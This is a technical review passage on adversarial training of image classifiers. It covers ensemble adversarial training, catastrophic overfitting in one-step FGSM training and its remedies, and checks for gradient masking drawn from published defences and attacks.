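Other methods try to prevent the degenerate solution directly. The local linearity penalty in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* gave a one-step-trained CIFAR-10 model 51% accuracy under 50-step PGD at 8/255, which matched training on a ten-step attack with a reported 3% of the computation. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls degenerate solutions "pseudo-robust shortcuts" and tries to block them by perturbing the model's weights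 during training. This takes only 7% longer than ordinary FGSM training, but if the perturbation is too small, the shortcuts still form, and if it is too large, the model loses accuracy on clean inputs.

A high FGSM score therefore doesn't show which solution an FGSM-trained model has reached. The same doubt applies to the hardened medical models in Eniolade's audit.

### Ensemble adversarial training

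Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training to address the problem they had diagnosed, that a model can weaken the attacks it trains on. The developer computes some adversarial examples on the model in training and others on fixed, pretrained models. Changes to the new model's parameters cannot weaken the examples from the fixed models.

They trained two Inception v3 models this way, one with two fixed models and one with three, and chose at random which model would supply the attacks for each batch. They then tested both on several one-step and multi-step attacks transferred from models held out of training.

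| Inception v3 model | Clean error | White-box Step-LL | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Undefended | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Trained on its own Step-LL examples | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Ensemble training, two fixed models | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Ensemble training, three fixed models | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

A white-box Step-LL test would rank these defences in the wrong order for black-box attacks. Of the three defended models, the one trained on its own examples had the lowest error under Step-LL and the highest under transferred attacks. Compared with that model, the one trained with three fixed models had an error 16.7 points higher under Step-LL but 7.4 points lower under the worst transferred attack. Its Step-LL error was higher partly because its training included fewer of its own Step-LL examples.

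Ensemble training also made Step-LL a somewhat better test. The attack reached only 7% of the highest loss found on the model trained on its own examples, but 13% on the model trained with two fixed models and 18% on the one trained with three. On the undefended model, it reached 19%.

An Inception ResNet v2 trained in the same way came first among 70 entries in the first round of a 2017 competition at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Its accuracy averaged 95.3% across other competitors' attacks, which were made without access to the model. The defence that won the final round had the same average, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% under some attacks.

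Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, soon found a stronger transfer attack on ensemble adversarial training. They used examples from a model trained on multi-step attacks, and accuracy fell from the reported 66.6% to 47.1%. They suggested that this attack was stronger because the earlier ones came from models trained on attacks of at most two steps. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged in a later version of *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that more elaborate black-box attacks could reduce their models' accuracy.

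Vivek and colleagues tested ensemble-trained models on FGSM examples from earlier copies of the same models. On CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, three ensemble-trained networks had worst-case accuracies between 35.65% and 37.43% at a budget of 8/255, compared with 44.04% for the same architecture trained only on its own FGSM examples. They proposed also training on examples from earlier copies, which raised the figure to 65.43%. But they tested this defence with one-step attacks much like those used in its training. Its measured worst-case accuracy rose to 67.41% when the budget doubled to 16/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, so the attacks at 16/255 must have missed some errors.

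White-box attacks were far more effective against models trained with ensemble adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues reported that their models did not resist R+Step-LL or iterative attacks when the attacker had access to the parameters, and that error rates were similar to those of the model trained on its own Step-LL examples. *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019) later found that ensemble training gave lower white-box accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house-number photos than training against an attacker that kept changing.

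Kannan and colleagues measured the failure on ImageNet with a set of white-box attacks that each aimed at a particular wrong class, using perturbations of up to 16/255 and up to ten steps. The lowest accuracy they reported across these attacks was 1.3% for the ensemble-trained model, 1.5% for Kurakin and colleagues' Step-LL-trained model and 0.7% for a model with no defence.

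## How does catastrophic overfitting escape a one-step test?

A network trained on one-step attacks can become robust at first and then lose that robustness within a single pass through the training data. Its accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero, while its accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this collapse catastrophic overfitting. A tester who runs only FGSM won't see the collapse and may conclude that the network has improved.

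### Choosing the wrong checkpoint

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded catastrophic overfitting in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, FGSM had been a good test of this network. The two accuracies were 3.4 points apart just before the drop, and the average loss under PGD had never exceeded 1.05 times that under FGSM.

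Developers often save a copy of the network, or checkpoint, after each epoch and keep the one that scores best on held-out images. If they ranked this run's checkpoints by FGSM accuracy, they would prefer the network with 86.7% to the one with 43.5%, even though the first has 0.0% accuracy under PGD and the second has 40.1%. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues similarly used FGSM error to decide when to stop training.

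Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, give a second example at 16/255. They trained a ResNet-18 on a version of FGSM with a random start and compared the final network with the checkpoint that did best under ten-step PGD.

| Test | Best checkpoint under PGD-10 | Final network |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean images | 54.69% | 80.80% |
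| FGSM | 34.31% | 76.62% |
| PGD-10 | 26.01% | 0.00% |
| PGD-50 | 17.85% | 0.00% |
| AutoAttack | 12.63% | 0.00% |

The collapsed network also has higher clean accuracy, so a developer who compared the networks on both clean and FGSM accuracy would choose the wrong one.

A small PGD test is enough to catch most collapses. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of 128 training images after each epoch, and stopped training when accuracy against it suddenly dropped. The test takes 640 gradient computations, while an epoch of FGSM training on 50,000 images takes 100,000, one per image for the attack and one for the update. With 128 images, an accuracy of 40% has a standard error of about four points, so a fall to zero is easy to see.

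Very short PGD attacks can fail in the same way as FGSM. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found that accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86% during a collapse, while ten-step PGD (PGD-10) was breaking the network. In another run with a different training method, accuracy under PGD-10 stayed high on the validation images although the network had lost its robustness on the test images. PGD-10 is therefore a much better guide than FGSM for choosing a checkpoint, but the chosen network still needs testing with a stronger attack.

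Stopping early also lowers accuracy on clean images. The network that Wong and colleagues obtained this way had 38.86% accuracy under PGD but only 71.14% on clean images, compared with 85.18% for the collapsed network. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes an alternative, which is to switch to PGD training when the collapse appears and return to FGSM once the network has recovered.

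### Random starts work up to a point

Wong and colleagues showed that a small change to the training attack could prevent the collapse at 8/255. For each image, the developer draws a random δ₀ from the whole box and computes

δ = clip(δ₀ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x + δ₀, y)), −ε, +ε), with α = 1.25ε.

The network then trains on x + δ. Compared with R+FGSM, the earlier randomised attack, this method draws its starting points from the whole box instead of a few fixed distances and takes a longer gradient step. On MNIST, these changes raised the networks' average accuracy against PGD over ten runs from 34.58% to 86.21% and cut the standard deviation from 36 points to 0.75.

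The next table shows CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. The PGD test used 50 steps and 10 restarts.

| Training attack | Clean | PGD | Training time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FGSM | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 min |
| Random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 min |
| Random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 min |
| Random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 min |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 min |

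With a step of 10/255, one-step training came within 4.6 points of PGD training in less than a fifth of the time. Wong and colleagues also checked small MNIST networks with an exact method at a budget of 0.1, and proved that 96.8% of images were safe for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. A network trained on one-step attacks can therefore be robust, and its high FGSM score may be correct.

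The random start stops working at larger budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and that the random start extended this to 9/255. At 10/255, the random-start networks had 0% accuracy under PGD. Early stopping helped, but at 16/255 it gave only 22.24% accuracy, compared with 30.65% for training on ten-step PGD. Two-step PGD training also collapsed once the budget was large enough.

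The exact limit depends on the training set-up. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) reports that random-start training already fails at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and at 6/255 on a dataset of house-number photos. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse with plain FGSM at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, random-start FGSM collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM did not, the reverse of their CIFAR-10 result. They did not repeat the ImageNet runs with different random seeds, so this reversal may be due to chance.

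### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by making the training examples more varied. FGSM alone only produces examples at the corners of the box of allowed perturbations, so a network might learn to resist attacks only at the corners.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by changing PGD training so that every example also ended at a corner. The network reached 50.64% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. Training only on corners therefore does not cause the collapse, as long as the attack chooses the corners well.

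They proposed instead that the random start helps by making the perturbations shorter. For an image with d values, the average squared length of a random-start perturbation is

d · (ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)).

With a random start and a step of α = 1.25ε, the perturbation has a typical length of 0.89ε√d, compared with ε√d for FGSM. At α = 2ε, the two lengths are equal, which fits the collapse that Wong and colleagues saw with a step of 16/255. The linear approximation is more accurate for shorter perturbations. As a check, Andriushchenko and Flammarion removed the randomness and cut the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255. With early stopping, accuracy under PGD rose from 36.35% to 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% they got with a random start.

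de Jorge and colleagues avoided catastrophic overfitting by adding more noise and removing the clip. Their perturbations were longer than those of the random-start method, so shorter perturbations are not necessary to prevent it. Their result does not explain why noise works, but it suggests that the length of the perturbation matters less than how well the gradient predicts the loss over the part of the perturbation that isn't random noise.

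### Gradients that stop agreeing

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a random point in the box:

average of cos(∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + η, y)), with η drawn uniformly from the box.

A loss that is linear throughout the box has an alignment of 1. In the run described above, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within the epoch of the collapse, so gradients at different points of the box became almost perpendicular. At the same time, the FGSM and PGD perturbations stopped pointing in similar directions.

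Because deep networks are hard to inspect, "Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training" reproduces catastrophic overfitting in a network with one convolutional layer and only four filters. One filter had turned into a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine-grained noise. Setting this filter to zero brought gradient alignment back up from 0.08 to 0.71.

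A simplified case shows how one filter can have this effect. Suppose a network has a single filter and applies it to 100 separate patches of the image, with a ReLU after each. The gradient contains a copy of the filter at every patch where the ReLU is active and zeros elsewhere. If all patches have equal weight in the output, the alignment between two points is

(patches active at both points) / √(patches active at the first × patches active at the second).

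Suppose 4 patches are active on the clean image, 50 are active after adding noise, and 2 are active both times. The alignment is then 2/√(4 × 50), or about 0.14. The filter that Andriushchenko and Flammarion found behaved similarly. Its output was negative for most patches of a clean image, and a little noise activated nearly half of them.

They could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks. He and colleagues later came close to doing so. In their experiment, described above, nearly all of a network's apparent robustness depended on one first-layer channel.

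Gradient alignment explains why FGSM stops finding errors, but it does not explain why training moves the network towards a loss with disagreeing gradients.

### Errors partway along the step

Kim, Lee and Lee found that a collapsed network may resist the full FGSM step but fail on a shorter step in the same direction. They called this decision boundary distortion, and *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* found it in its own FGSM-trained network. This is the same kind of overshoot described earlier, but here training created it. The network learns to classify the image correctly at the distance the attack always moves, but still makes errors at shorter distances.

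In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, at many step lengths. Its accuracy dropped sharply at a step of 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255. When they stepped against the sign of the gradient, where the linear approximation predicts a lower loss, accuracy dropped sharply at 6/255 but not at 2/255. They call this pattern epsilon overfitting.

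Trying several step lengths along one line, the remedy for overshoot described earlier, is also a cheap check for a collapse. Here the tester tries both directions:

x + t · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)), for t = ±1/255, ±2/255, …, ±8/255.

All 16 points lie inside the 8/255 box, so an error at any of them is a real failure and the tester counts the image as broken. For 10,000 images, this takes 10,000 gradients and 160,000 forward passes, which is far less computation than a long PGD test with restarts.

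Accuracy at any step length within the full budget is also an upper bound on robust accuracy at that budget, so a network that scores 85% at the full step and 30% at a quarter of it has a robust accuracy of at most 30%. A tester who runs FGSM only at the training budget is testing the very length at which the collapsed network has learned to do well.

The check can still miss errors because it searches only one line through a box with thousands of dimensions. In Pan's collapsed network, the average cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions was 0.00, so PGD was moving in directions almost unrelated to that line. A network that passes at every length has passed a slightly stronger one-step test, and its true robustness may be much lower than the test indicates.

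The step size may also suit some training images better than others. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) divided CIFAR-10 into subsets by the size of the images' gradients and trained separate networks on them. As the step size increased, the networks trained on images with large gradients collapsed first. This supports choosing a step size for each image instead of using one for the whole dataset.

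### Attacked images with a lower loss

FGSM takes one step meant to raise the loss, but if the loss rises and then falls steeply along that step, the attacked image can end up with a lower loss than the clean one. Researchers call these images abnormal adversarial examples, and they explain how accuracy under FGSM can exceed clean accuracy. Teymourian and colleagues cite earlier findings that these examples become more common during catastrophic overfitting. In their own analysis, they link most of them to steps of the same length as in training.

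Abnormal examples, which are easier for the network to classify than the original images, also make catastrophic overfitting harder to correct, because training on them does little to fix errors elsewhere in the box of allowed perturbations. Some defences therefore penalise these examples. One of them, N-AAER, reached 47.38% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, according to results that Pan reproduces. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, it averaged 8.74% with a standard deviation of 11.65 points, so penalising abnormal examples did not reliably prevent failure.

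### Shortcuts and triggers

Other explanations concern what the network learns. The degenerate solution and label leaking, both described earlier, are shortcuts that lower the training loss without making the network robust.

Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone adds a pattern called a trigger to some training images and the network learns to give a particular answer whenever the trigger appears. They propose that FGSM perturbations contain a weak trigger for each class, which the network learns to recognise instead of the image's contents.

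To test this, they kept a running average of the perturbation directions for each class and added a term to the training loss that pushed new perturbations away from that average. At 16/255, the ordinary random-start network finished training with 0.00% accuracy under PGD-10. With the added term, it finished with 33.99% under PGD-10 and a believable 44.15% under FGSM.

The term prevented the collapse in these runs, but other penalties can too, and the term may work by smoothing the loss instead of removing a trigger. Other results from Zhao and colleagues also fit the trigger explanation less well. A strong trigger for each class should make the perturbations for different classes easier to separate, but they were easy to separate before the collapse and overlapped almost completely afterwards. Zhao and colleagues answer that the trigger is only a small part of the perturbation.

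In the random-label experiment by He and colleagues, the network trained at a budget of 8/255 read the label from the perturbation far less often than the one trained at 16/255. Reading labels from perturbations therefore seems to explain collapses well at large budgets but only partly at smaller ones.

Zhao and colleagues also tried methods for removing backdoors. After a collapse, they trained the whole network on clean images for one epoch, then resumed one-step training. All three runs with the random-start method stayed stable, with a final accuracy of 21.75% under PGD-50. But they warn that a network repaired this way tends to collapse again. They had more lasting success with a penalty on weights that are unusually large for their layer, which also kept all three runs stable.

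### Does the training loss reward the collapse?

Pan's 2026 explanation differs most from the others. Pan trained networks with plain FGSM and, every 100 batches, saved both the current weights and a running average of past weights. Between two of these saves, the current weights' accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while their clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged network's PGD-10 accuracy stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

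Pan then moved in small steps from the averaged weights to the current ones and recomputed the attack at each step. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along the path, but for the networks saved after the collapse, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69% to 77% in relative terms. Pan concludes that the network drifts into the collapse because random noise in training moves the weights in directions that hardly affect the training loss, so the loss doesn't push them back.

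If Pan is right, collapse does not lower the training loss, whereas in the shortcut and trigger explanations the network collapses because doing so lowers the loss. The evidence for pure drift is not strong. Averaged weights often perform better than current ones, so the comparison may hide an improvement between the current weights before and after the collapse. Pan's training also used label smoothing, which keeps the loss well above zero even for ideal predictions, so a small percentage change in the loss can still be important. Pan also accepts that the drift in plain FGSM training has a consistent direction and eventually moves the averaged weights too, which suggests that something is driving the change.

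The drift explanation is more convincing as a description of how fast the collapse happens. The main fall in accuracy took only 75 batches, but about 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median image. Images whose clean versions had the smallest margins tended to fail first.

The geometric explanations are compatible, since disagreeing gradients, errors partway along the step and abnormal examples all result from a loss that bends sharply inside the box. Shortcuts and triggers also fit this geometry, because a network that responds strongly to a faint pattern in the perturbation must have a loss that changes quickly over small distances. Researchers still disagree about what starts the bending, and the experiments so far do not settle it.

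### GradAlign

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, penalises disagreement between gradients. For each batch, the developer

1. computes the gradient g at the clean images and makes FGSM examples from it,
2. draws a random η from the box and computes the gradient g′ at x + η,
3. updates the weights to lower L(x_FGSM, y) + λ · (1 − cos(g, g′)).

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The last step takes a lot of computation because it requires differentiating the gradients in the penalty. Training took about three times as long as with FGSM.

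GradAlign prevented the collapse at every budget that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried on CIFAR-10, including 24/255 and 32/255. But in Zhao and colleagues' experiments at 16/255, training with GradAlign collapsed in all three runs, and the final network had 69.51% accuracy under FGSM and 0.00% under PGD-10. They used a different training set-up, so the strength of GradAlign's penalty may need to be retuned for each set-up. A developer who uses GradAlign still has to check for a collapse.

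### N-FGSM

de Jorge and colleagues found a cheaper method, N-FGSM, which adds stronger noise and does not clip the result. For each image, the developer

1. draws η uniformly from −2ε to 2ε for each input value,
2. computes the gradient at x + η,
3. trains on x + η + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x + η, y)).

Clipping to the ε box would undo much of the attack. If the noise moves an input value by 2ε, the gradient step leaves it either ε or 3ε from the original value. Clipping would reduce 3ε to ε, so the gradient would have no effect on that value. Without clipping, a training image can lie up to 3ε from the original, outside the box that the tester will search. De Jorge and colleagues treat the noise as data augmentation, like random cropping, and apply the attack to the noisy image.

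N-FGSM needs only one gradient per attack, and de Jorge and colleagues report that it matches or beats GradAlign with a third of the compute. Plots of the loss after training show a smooth surface like GradAlign's, without the sharp peak that appears after catastrophic overfitting.

### SORA

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, changes the step size during training according to how much the loss curves. For each batch, the developer

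1. draws a random start η from the box, computes the gradient g at x + η, and takes its sign, p,
2. draws a separate step length for each input value, between 0 and a current maximum α\*,
3. moves each value by its step length in the direction p, and keeps the result within the valid range for pixels,
4. computes the gradients at the new point, using one for the weights and the other, g′, to measure curvature,
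5. updates a running average, v, of p·g′/‖g‖₁, and sets α\* = α₀/(1 − v) for the next batch, up to a fixed maximum.

The ratio p·g′/‖g‖₁ compares the slope of the loss at the end of the step with its slope at the start. If the loss is linear, the ratio is 1 and the method uses the largest step allowed. If the slope has halved, the ratio is 0.5 and α\* is 2α₀. A negative ratio means the step has gone past a peak, and α\* falls below α₀.

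The formula for α\* comes from treating the loss as a quadratic, so its slope along the direction p changes at a constant rate. If the slope has fallen to a fraction v of its original value after a distance α₀, it reaches zero at α₀/(1 − v), where the loss peaks. The random step lengths also prevent the network from adapting to a single distance.

Computing g′ takes almost no extra work because the developer needs a backward pass to update the weights anyway. The cosine between g and g′ can serve as a warning. In one FGSM run, it began to fall at batch 3,775, while the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated only around batch 3,825. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) found another early sign using a two-step attack that averages the corners that successive gradients point to. When the gradients point to different corners, the average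 moves towards the centre of the box and the perturbation gets shorter. The shorter perturbation revealed the collapse even though the attack fooled the network on only 16% of images.

Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA consistently prevented the collapse with the same settings across several datasets and architectures, and that it matched or exceeded the robustness of earlier methods.

### The remaining gap to PGD training

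These methods are hard to compare because papers use different networks, training schedules and tests. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reran more than twenty methods under shared conditions, but did not include SORA. The results below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over three runs of 100 epochs. SSAT, by Kim, Lee and Lee, searches for a suitable step size for each image. LIET, which Pan and Yao helped to develop, is designed to remove label information from training.

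| Training method | Clean | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 42.49% | 37.28% | 33 min |
| FGSM with a random start | 77.66% | 48.27% | 43.09% | 32 min |
| SSAT | 84.80% | 51.46% | 38.33% | 35 min |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 53.07% | 47.77% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 52.87% | 47.99% | 94 min |
| LIET | 80.68% | 55.97% | 49.99% | 43 min |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.36% | 54.17% | 50.49% | 117 min |

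N-FGSM and GradAlign are almost equal in robustness, but N-FGSM takes about a third of the time. Under AutoAttack, N-FGSM is 2.7 points behind PGD training, and LIET is only half a point behind. Pan and Yao do not give the number of PGD steps used in training, so it may not be ten. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET scored 19.88% and PGD training scored 19.77%.

Plain FGSM training has 37.28% accuracy in this table, although Wong and colleagues measured 0.00%. Checkpoint selection is probably the main reason. Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images, which would normally come from before any collapse. Their figures therefore show how good a network each method can produce when PGD is used to choose the checkpoint. A developer who chose it with FGSM could get a far less robust network.

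The random-start results had a standard deviation of 5.33 points under AutoAttack, compared with 0.41 for N-FGSM. Pan and Yao attribute the large variation to catastrophic overfitting and sensitivity to the starting weights.

PGD also overstates the robustness of some of the methods. SSAT lost 13.1 points between PGD-50 and AutoAttack, while PGD training lost 3.7. LIET led PGD training by 1.8 points under PGD-50 but trailed it under AutoAttack.

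The differences can be larger at bigger budgets. At 16/255, Zhao and colleagues combined their weight penalty with a one-step method that starts from perturbations saved in earlier epochs. The final network had 32.73% accuracy under PGD-50 but 22.21% under AutoAttack. Under PGD-50 alone, it looks better than PGD-10 training, for which Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported 30.65% in a similar test.

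## Can comparing one-step and multi-step results expose false robustness?

PGD should break at least as many images as FGSM on the same model and at the same perturbation budget, because it can correct its direction along the way. If FGSM breaks more, the PGD search is failing, and the model may be less robust than its PGD accuracy suggests. Testers use this comparison and a few related checks to look for gradient masking. A failed check is a good reason to distrust a result, but some defences have passed every check and still been far less robust than they appeared.

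### When FGSM beats PGD

*Fortified Networks* (Lamb, Binas and colleagues, 2018) describes checking that iterative attacks with small steps always do more damage than a single large step. If they don't, the iterative attack may be stuck in a region where the gradients are not useful.

The multi-step attack may also be badly set up. Suppose the budget is 8/255 and PGD takes ten steps of 0.5/255 from the clean image. PGD can then move each pixel value by at most 5/255, while FGSM moves it by the full 8/255, so FGSM will do more damage to any model that is close to linear. Poor settings may also explain the results of Zarras et al.

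Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found a less obvious cause in the PGD code of four widely used Python attack libraries. The code returned the last point of the search, even if the search had passed through an adversarial example earlier and then left it. When they repeated the original tests of two published defences, this happened on 23% and 33% of the images. They also found that another defence, an ensemble of networks, had 48% accuracy under its original ten-step PGD test but 0% under 100 steps.

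Even a well-run PGD attack can miss an error that FGSM finds. Counting an image as broken when either attack succeeds gives a more reliable accuracy figure to report, but that figure doesn't show which attack broke more images, so the tester should compare the separate results first. If FGSM still breaks clearly more images after the tester has corrected the step size, number of steps and code, PGD's search is probably getting stuck.

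### Five warning signs

This comparison is one of five warning signs that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking caused by a defence's design, rather than masking that a model learns during one-step training. They describe three types. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence contains an operation with no useful derivative. Stochastic gradients change between runs because the defence uses randomness. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a very long chain of computations.

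The five signs, with the reason for each, are:

1. One-step attacks do better than iterative attacks. The iterative attack has probably become stuck at a local peak of the loss.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks. A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, so the gradients are probably misleading the attack.
3. Attacks with no limit on the change do not reach 100% success. Such an attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else, so the attack is missing errors that certainly exist.
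4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples. If trying 100,000 or so random points in the box reveals an error, a gradient-based attack should have found one too.
5. A larger budget does not increase success. A much larger box should contain many more errors, and the attack should find them.

The fifth sign is that accuracy barely falls when the attack budget grows. Lamb and colleagues reported 81.80% accuracy under FGSM on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.03, and 80.47% at 0.3. The two results come from different networks, because each network was trained on the same attack settings used to test it. Still, such a small difference is what one would expect if the networks had learned to resist FGSM specifically.

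### Nine defences from ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly.

The table gives accuracy under the new attacks. Most tests used a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The test of cascade adversarial training used 0.015, and the tests of input transformations and Defense-GAN limited the root-mean-square change instead.

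| Defence | Method | Gradient problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Thermometer encoding | Converts each colour value into ones and zeros | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects attacks from distances to neighbouring inputs | Shattered | 5% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | Shattered, sometimes also stochastic | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | Stochastic | 0% |
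| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the input towards a more probable image | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the input with an image from a generator | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| PGD training | Trains on PGD examples | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adds attacks computed on an earlier model | None found | 15% |

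The second warning sign was already visible in the original paper on thermometer encoding. The encoding was designed to break the linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. With ten levels, a colour value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds the six thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6. Raising the value to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient through the encoding is zero.

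The developers therefore built an iterative attack that worked on the encoded values. Under this attack, accuracy was 50% with the encoding alone and 80% with both the encoding and adversarial training. But when they transferred attacks from an ordinary adversarially trained model, accuracy with both defenses fell from 80% to 67%. An attacker without access to the gradients did better than one with full access, so the white-box attack must have missed many errors.

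Athalye and colleagues attacked the encoding with a method they call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real encoding on the forward pass, so the predictions are exact. On the backward pass, the attacker replaces the k-th digit of the code with the ramp

min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1).

This ramp has a slope of 1 wherever the colour value x is above the threshold k/10, so the attacker gets a usable gradient. Because the gradient is only approximate, the attack may need more steps.

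When the model used only the encoding, BPDA reduced its accuracy from 50% to 0%, and to 1% at about half the perturbation budget. When the model was also adversarially trained, BPDA reduced its accuracy from 80% to 30%, below the 47% for PGD training without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network had trained against a weak attack and could not resist a stronger one.

Stochastic activation pruning had been tested with only a single gradient step, so there was no multi-step result to compare. The defense randomly turns off neurons, which makes the gradient vary from run to run. Athalye and colleagues therefore averaged the gradients from ten runs at every step, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT), and fixed a numerical problem in the backward pass. Accuracy fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

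### When PGD beats FGSM by a wide margin

If a model has 77% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD, the FGSM result is the misleading one.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) proposes a wide gap of this kind as a further sign of gradient masking. Gomes tested 25 CIFAR-10 models with FGSM, 25-step PGD, AutoAttack and SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs. The table shows ten of the models at a budget of 8/255, and its last column gives the average cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations. Most accuracies are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests that the tests used about 200 images, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

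| Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack | Cosine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 97.5% | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.06 |
| PGD-trained, 8/255 | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% | 0.72 |
| FGSM-trained, 8/255, stable | 67.0% | 33.5% | 27.5% | 40.0% | 26.0% | 0.70 |
| FGSM-trained, 8/255, collapsed | 78.0% | 73.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 |
| FGSM-trained, 16/255 | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 |
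| Step-LL-trained, 16/255 | 70.5% | 57.0% | 3.0% | 8.0% | 1.5% | 0.22 |
| Gradient clipping | 93.0% | 54.0% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0.0% | 0.12 |
| Wong and colleagues' defence | 83.5% | 55.0% | 49.5% | 60.0% | 42.5% | 0.69 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 91.5% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 39.0% | 0.45 |
| Feature scattering | 87.0% | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 39.0% | 0.48 |

FGSM did not beat PGD on any of the 25 models, so the first warning sign never appeared. Gomes still concluded that six of them masked their gradients: the collapsed network, the two models trained on one-step attacks at 16/255, two of the last three in the table (all but Wong and colleagues' defence), and the model trained with gradient clipping, which limits the size of weight updates.

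A wide gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy identifies four of the six, with gaps of 42.5 to 77 points. But the undefended ResNet-18, whose accuracy under PGD is zero, also has a gap of 43 points. A wide gap therefore shows that the gradient at the clean image is a poor guide to the rest of the box, whether or not a defence causes this. Gomes's argument is also tentative, and the preprint still contains a drafting note with doubts about part of it.

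Adversarial interpolation and feature scattering, two published training methods, show the opposite problem. AutoAttack lowers the accuracy of both to 39%, even though their accuracies under FGSM and PGD differ by only 2.5 and 4 points, which would not normally raise suspicion. The fifth warning sign was more useful here. When Gomes doubled the budget to 16/255, accuracy under PGD fell by only 3.5 points for adversarial interpolation and 6 for feature scattering, compared with 26 to 34 points for the other nine published defences.

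Results for the third sign can depend on the attack. Gomes's PGD attack with no limit reduced the accuracy of a published defence by Carmon and colleagues to zero. Pintor and colleagues tested a defence from the same paper with two other gradient-based attacks, which failed on three or four of ten images even without a limit.

### Measuring the degree of masking

Gomes also looked for measures of how severe the masking is. The two that worked best were the FGSM–PGD cosine in the table and PGD collinearity, which is the average cosine between the perturbations at successive PGD steps. Collinearity falls when the attack keeps changing direction. It was about 0.30 for adversarial interpolation and 0.31 for feature scattering, compared with 0.53 to 0.67 for the other published defences.

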